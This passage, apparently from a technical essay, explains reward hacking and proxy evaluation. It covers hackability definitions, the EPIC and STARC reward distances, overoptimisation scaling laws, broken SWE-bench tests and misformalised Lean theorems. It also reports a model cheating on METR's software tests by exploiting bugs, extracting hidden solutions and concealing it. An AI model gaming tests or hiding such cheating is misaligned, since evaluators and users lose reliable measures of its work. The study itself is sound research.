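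1. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither function is constant. Take a policy that is best by both functions and one that is worst by both. A lottery between them can match any other policy's value on the proxy, and another lottery can match its value on the goal.
2. Suppose some policy $\pi$ matches a 60% chance of the best policy on the proxy but only a 40% chance on the goal.
3. A lottery with a 50% chance of the best policy then does worse than $\pi$ on the proxy and better on the goal. Switching from the lottery to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the goal, so the proxy is hackable after all.
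4. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that both functions rank all policies in the same order.

A proxy can be unhackable without matching the goal's ranking if the comparison is limited to a finite list of policies. Limiting it to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't allow this.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low score to some policy that achieves the goal very well. They point out that a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so its owner needn't worry that the dishwashing reward gives no credit for doing so. A hackable proxy also may not lead to reward hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others in which optimising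 an imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the goal are correlated, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference policy. Even a perfect correlation under the reference policy doesn't make a proxy safe to maximise. Suppose the diamond robot's reference policy is a coin flip between Make and Wait. Expected reward and expected utility are perfectly correlated for these two actions, and the policy has an expected utility of 0.4. But Photo maximises the reward and yields no diamonds.

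### Distances between reward functions

Both definitions give only a yes or no. Subtracting one reward function from another is a misleading way to measure how different they are, because the result depends on the units. It would also make the rewards $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ look almost equal, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

Training an agent on the proxy and observing the result isn't enough either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst option.

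Their distance, EPIC, first removes differences that never affect which policy is best. One of these is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount. For example, a designer might give a robot 2 points for stepping up to the press and take 2 points away when it leaves. Ignoring the discount, the robot can't profit by going back and forth. EPIC replaces each reward function with

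$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbf E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $A$ is a random action and $S$ and $S'$ are random states. If shaping makes it more attractive to enter a state, it makes leaving that state less attractive, and the averages cancel the two effects. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

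$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Since correlation doesn't depend on units, rescaling a reward doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

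$$J_A(\pi_A)-J_A(\pi_B)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards, and $K$ depends on how well the coverage distribution matches the moves the two policies make. If the distribution leaves out a move they make, no finite $K$ works and there is no guarantee. Even with $K=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the bound multiplies the distance by $320\lVert R_A\rVert_2$. If the distribution gives equal weight to every possible move between 32 states using 4 actions, $K$ can be as large as 4,096. The bound is therefore of little use unless the distance is tiny.

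EPIC also compares rewards for moves that can't happen in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate for these moves because they lie outside its training data. The paper proposes another distance, DARD, that accounts for which moves are possible.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also adjusts for differences between rewards that disappear on average. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each diamond the press makes, and another gives 0.8 whenever the robot runs the press. If the press works 80% of the time, both give the same average reward per run, so they rank all policies in the same order. EPIC treats the two rewards as different, while STARC gives them a distance of 0.

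STARC removes potential shaping and differences in how the reward for an action is spread over its possible results, then rescales both rewards and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 if and only if the rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees low regret whenever an agent switches to a policy that is at least as good under the proxy, even if that policy is not the best one. The largest possible loss from such a switch, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance, so a large distance means that some switch would cause a large loss.

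This stronger guarantee applies only to the environment used in the calculation. If the press wears out and works only 30% of the time, the owner who pays for diamonds then pays an average of 0.3 per attempt, while the other still pays 0.8. Their rewards may rank policies differently, and the old distance of 0 no longer applies. EPIC's distance doesn't depend on how reliable the press is, so it's more useful when the robot may move to another room.

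In randomly generated environments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and checked how well each distance predicted regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the same type of norm. In a simulated robot arm task with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates put the five rewards they compared in the right order but were much too high. A reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0 but came out at about 0.90, while the exact opposite of the true reward came out at 1.71.

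A distance describes the worst possible change of policy, which may not be the one the agent makes. For the diamond robot's single decision, correlating the expected utilities of Make, Photo and Wait (0.8, 0 and 0) with their expected rewards (0.74, 1 and 0.1) and converting the result with EPIC's formula gives a distance of 0.62. If a worse photograph earned only 0.75, the distance would be 0.51, and at 0.73 it would be 0.49. The drop from 0.75 to 0.73 moves a reward-maximising robot from Photo to Make, but it hardly changes the worst case. At 0.73, a robot that chooses Make 98% of the time and otherwise waits would still earn slightly more by switching to Photo.

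An evaluator needs both the true reward and the proxy to calculate any of these distances. Gleave and colleagues note that evaluators can rarely do this outside benchmarks.

### Optimising a proxy too far

*Goodhart's law* is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimise the language model's answers to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the goal. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the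 labels.

They optimised each proxy by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, this is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gains in gold score fit

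$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By $d=5$ the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

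Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence.

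Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy, rather than falling. The decline therefore suggests a different kind of noise, or answers that the proxy systematically overrates, as the camera does with the photograph.

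The divergence isn't a general measure of how much an agent has optimised. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Changes unrelated to the reward can also increase it, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect on behaviour.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the choice of an answer as picking from many independent values with standard deviation $\sigma$, using only a limited number of comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed divergence and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

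$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

More optimisation helps only up to a limit that depends on the amount of data. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, that limit is a divergence of about 8.7 nats. Each additional comparison also helps less than the one before. Raising the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, but increases the achievable gain by only about 41%.

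Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the formula describes the largest gain the data can support, which levels off instead of falling. A developer can use it to work out when further optimisation stops being useful, but not how much damage further optimisation will do.

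Both experiments can measure the decline exactly, because their goal is another model's score. If that model makes errors of its own, an answer can get a high gold score even though people dislike it.

### When the test itself is in doubt

In ordinary evaluations, nobody has a gold score to check against. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

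| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

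How to count a run that cheated depends on the question. For a customer who wants working software, counting it as a failure is reasonable, because the run produced none. But if the question is what the model can do, the run doesn't show that the model would have failed without cheating, just as a robot that chooses Photo hasn't shown that it can't run the press. Counting the run as a success is wrong for both purposes, since a stolen solution isn't evidence that the model could have written one.

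A proxy can also understate success. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix a bug in real software, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having experts remove faulty problems from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests accepted only one way of fixing the bug, and others checked for features the task description never mentioned.

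The audited problems were ones that models often failed, which made them unusually likely to have bad tests, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the roughly 82 problems found to have bad tests make up about 16% of the 500, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could lose up to 16 percentage points.

OpenAI also found that the models it tested could reproduce the original human fix for some problems, probably because they had seen it in training. A test that rejects other correct solutions can therefore score a model too high if it remembers the original fix and too low if it works out its own. The total score doesn't show how much of each error it contains.

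### Machine-checked proof

In some mathematical tasks, the evaluator can check the goal itself. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a user writes a statement in a formal language, and a program checks whether each step of a proposed proof follows from the rules. The utility function is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. An agent can score 1 with an ugly proof or one it found by luck, but not with an invalid one unless the checker has a bug.

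The checker succeeds where the diamond robot's camera fails because the proof file contains everything that determines whether the proof is valid. A picture can look the same whether or not there is a diamond, and a second camera would only record the same photograph. An agent might tamper with the computer that reports the checker's result, but the evaluator can copy the file and check it on another machine.

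Lean lets users fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder or add new axioms, so an agent could assume what it was supposed to prove. The evaluator should therefore fix the theorem statement in advance and check which axioms the proof uses.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't say what its author meant. Small slips can make a hard problem trivial or a true statement false. In the examples below, the variables in the formal version are natural numbers, which in Lean include 0:

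| What the author meant | What the author wrote | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If $x-5=3$, then $x=8$ | If $x+5=3$, then $x=8$ | Provable, but so is $x=9$, because no natural number meets the condition |
| $a^3+b^3=c^3$ has no solution in positive whole numbers | $a^3+b^3=c^3$ has no solution | False, because $0^3+1^3=1^3$ |
| For any whole numbers, $(a-b)+b=a$ | The same formula | False, because Lean defines $2-3$ as 0 for natural numbers, and $0+3=3$ |
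| For every number $n$, there is a prime $p>n$ | For every prime $p$, there is a number $n<p$ | Provable in one line, because $n=0$ always works |

The checker's verdict on the written statement is correct in every row. An agent that proves the statement in the first or last row receives a full score without doing what the author wanted. In the other two rows, an honest agent can never succeed, even though the intended statement is true. Similarly, a correct bug fix can fail a faulty test.

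Some of these mistakes are easy to detect automatically. Looking for a number that meets the condition exposes the first, and trying to disprove the statement exposes the second and third. Neither check catches the last, because the statement is true and its condition can be met. Someone who knows what the author meant has to read the formal version to notice that the author swapped "for every" and "there is".

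Proof assistants can also check claims about physical systems, but only through a formal model. For example, one could prove that a policy produces a diamond with probability at least 0.8 in a model of the room. The proof would be about the model, so it would remain valid even if the press in the real room were unplugged.
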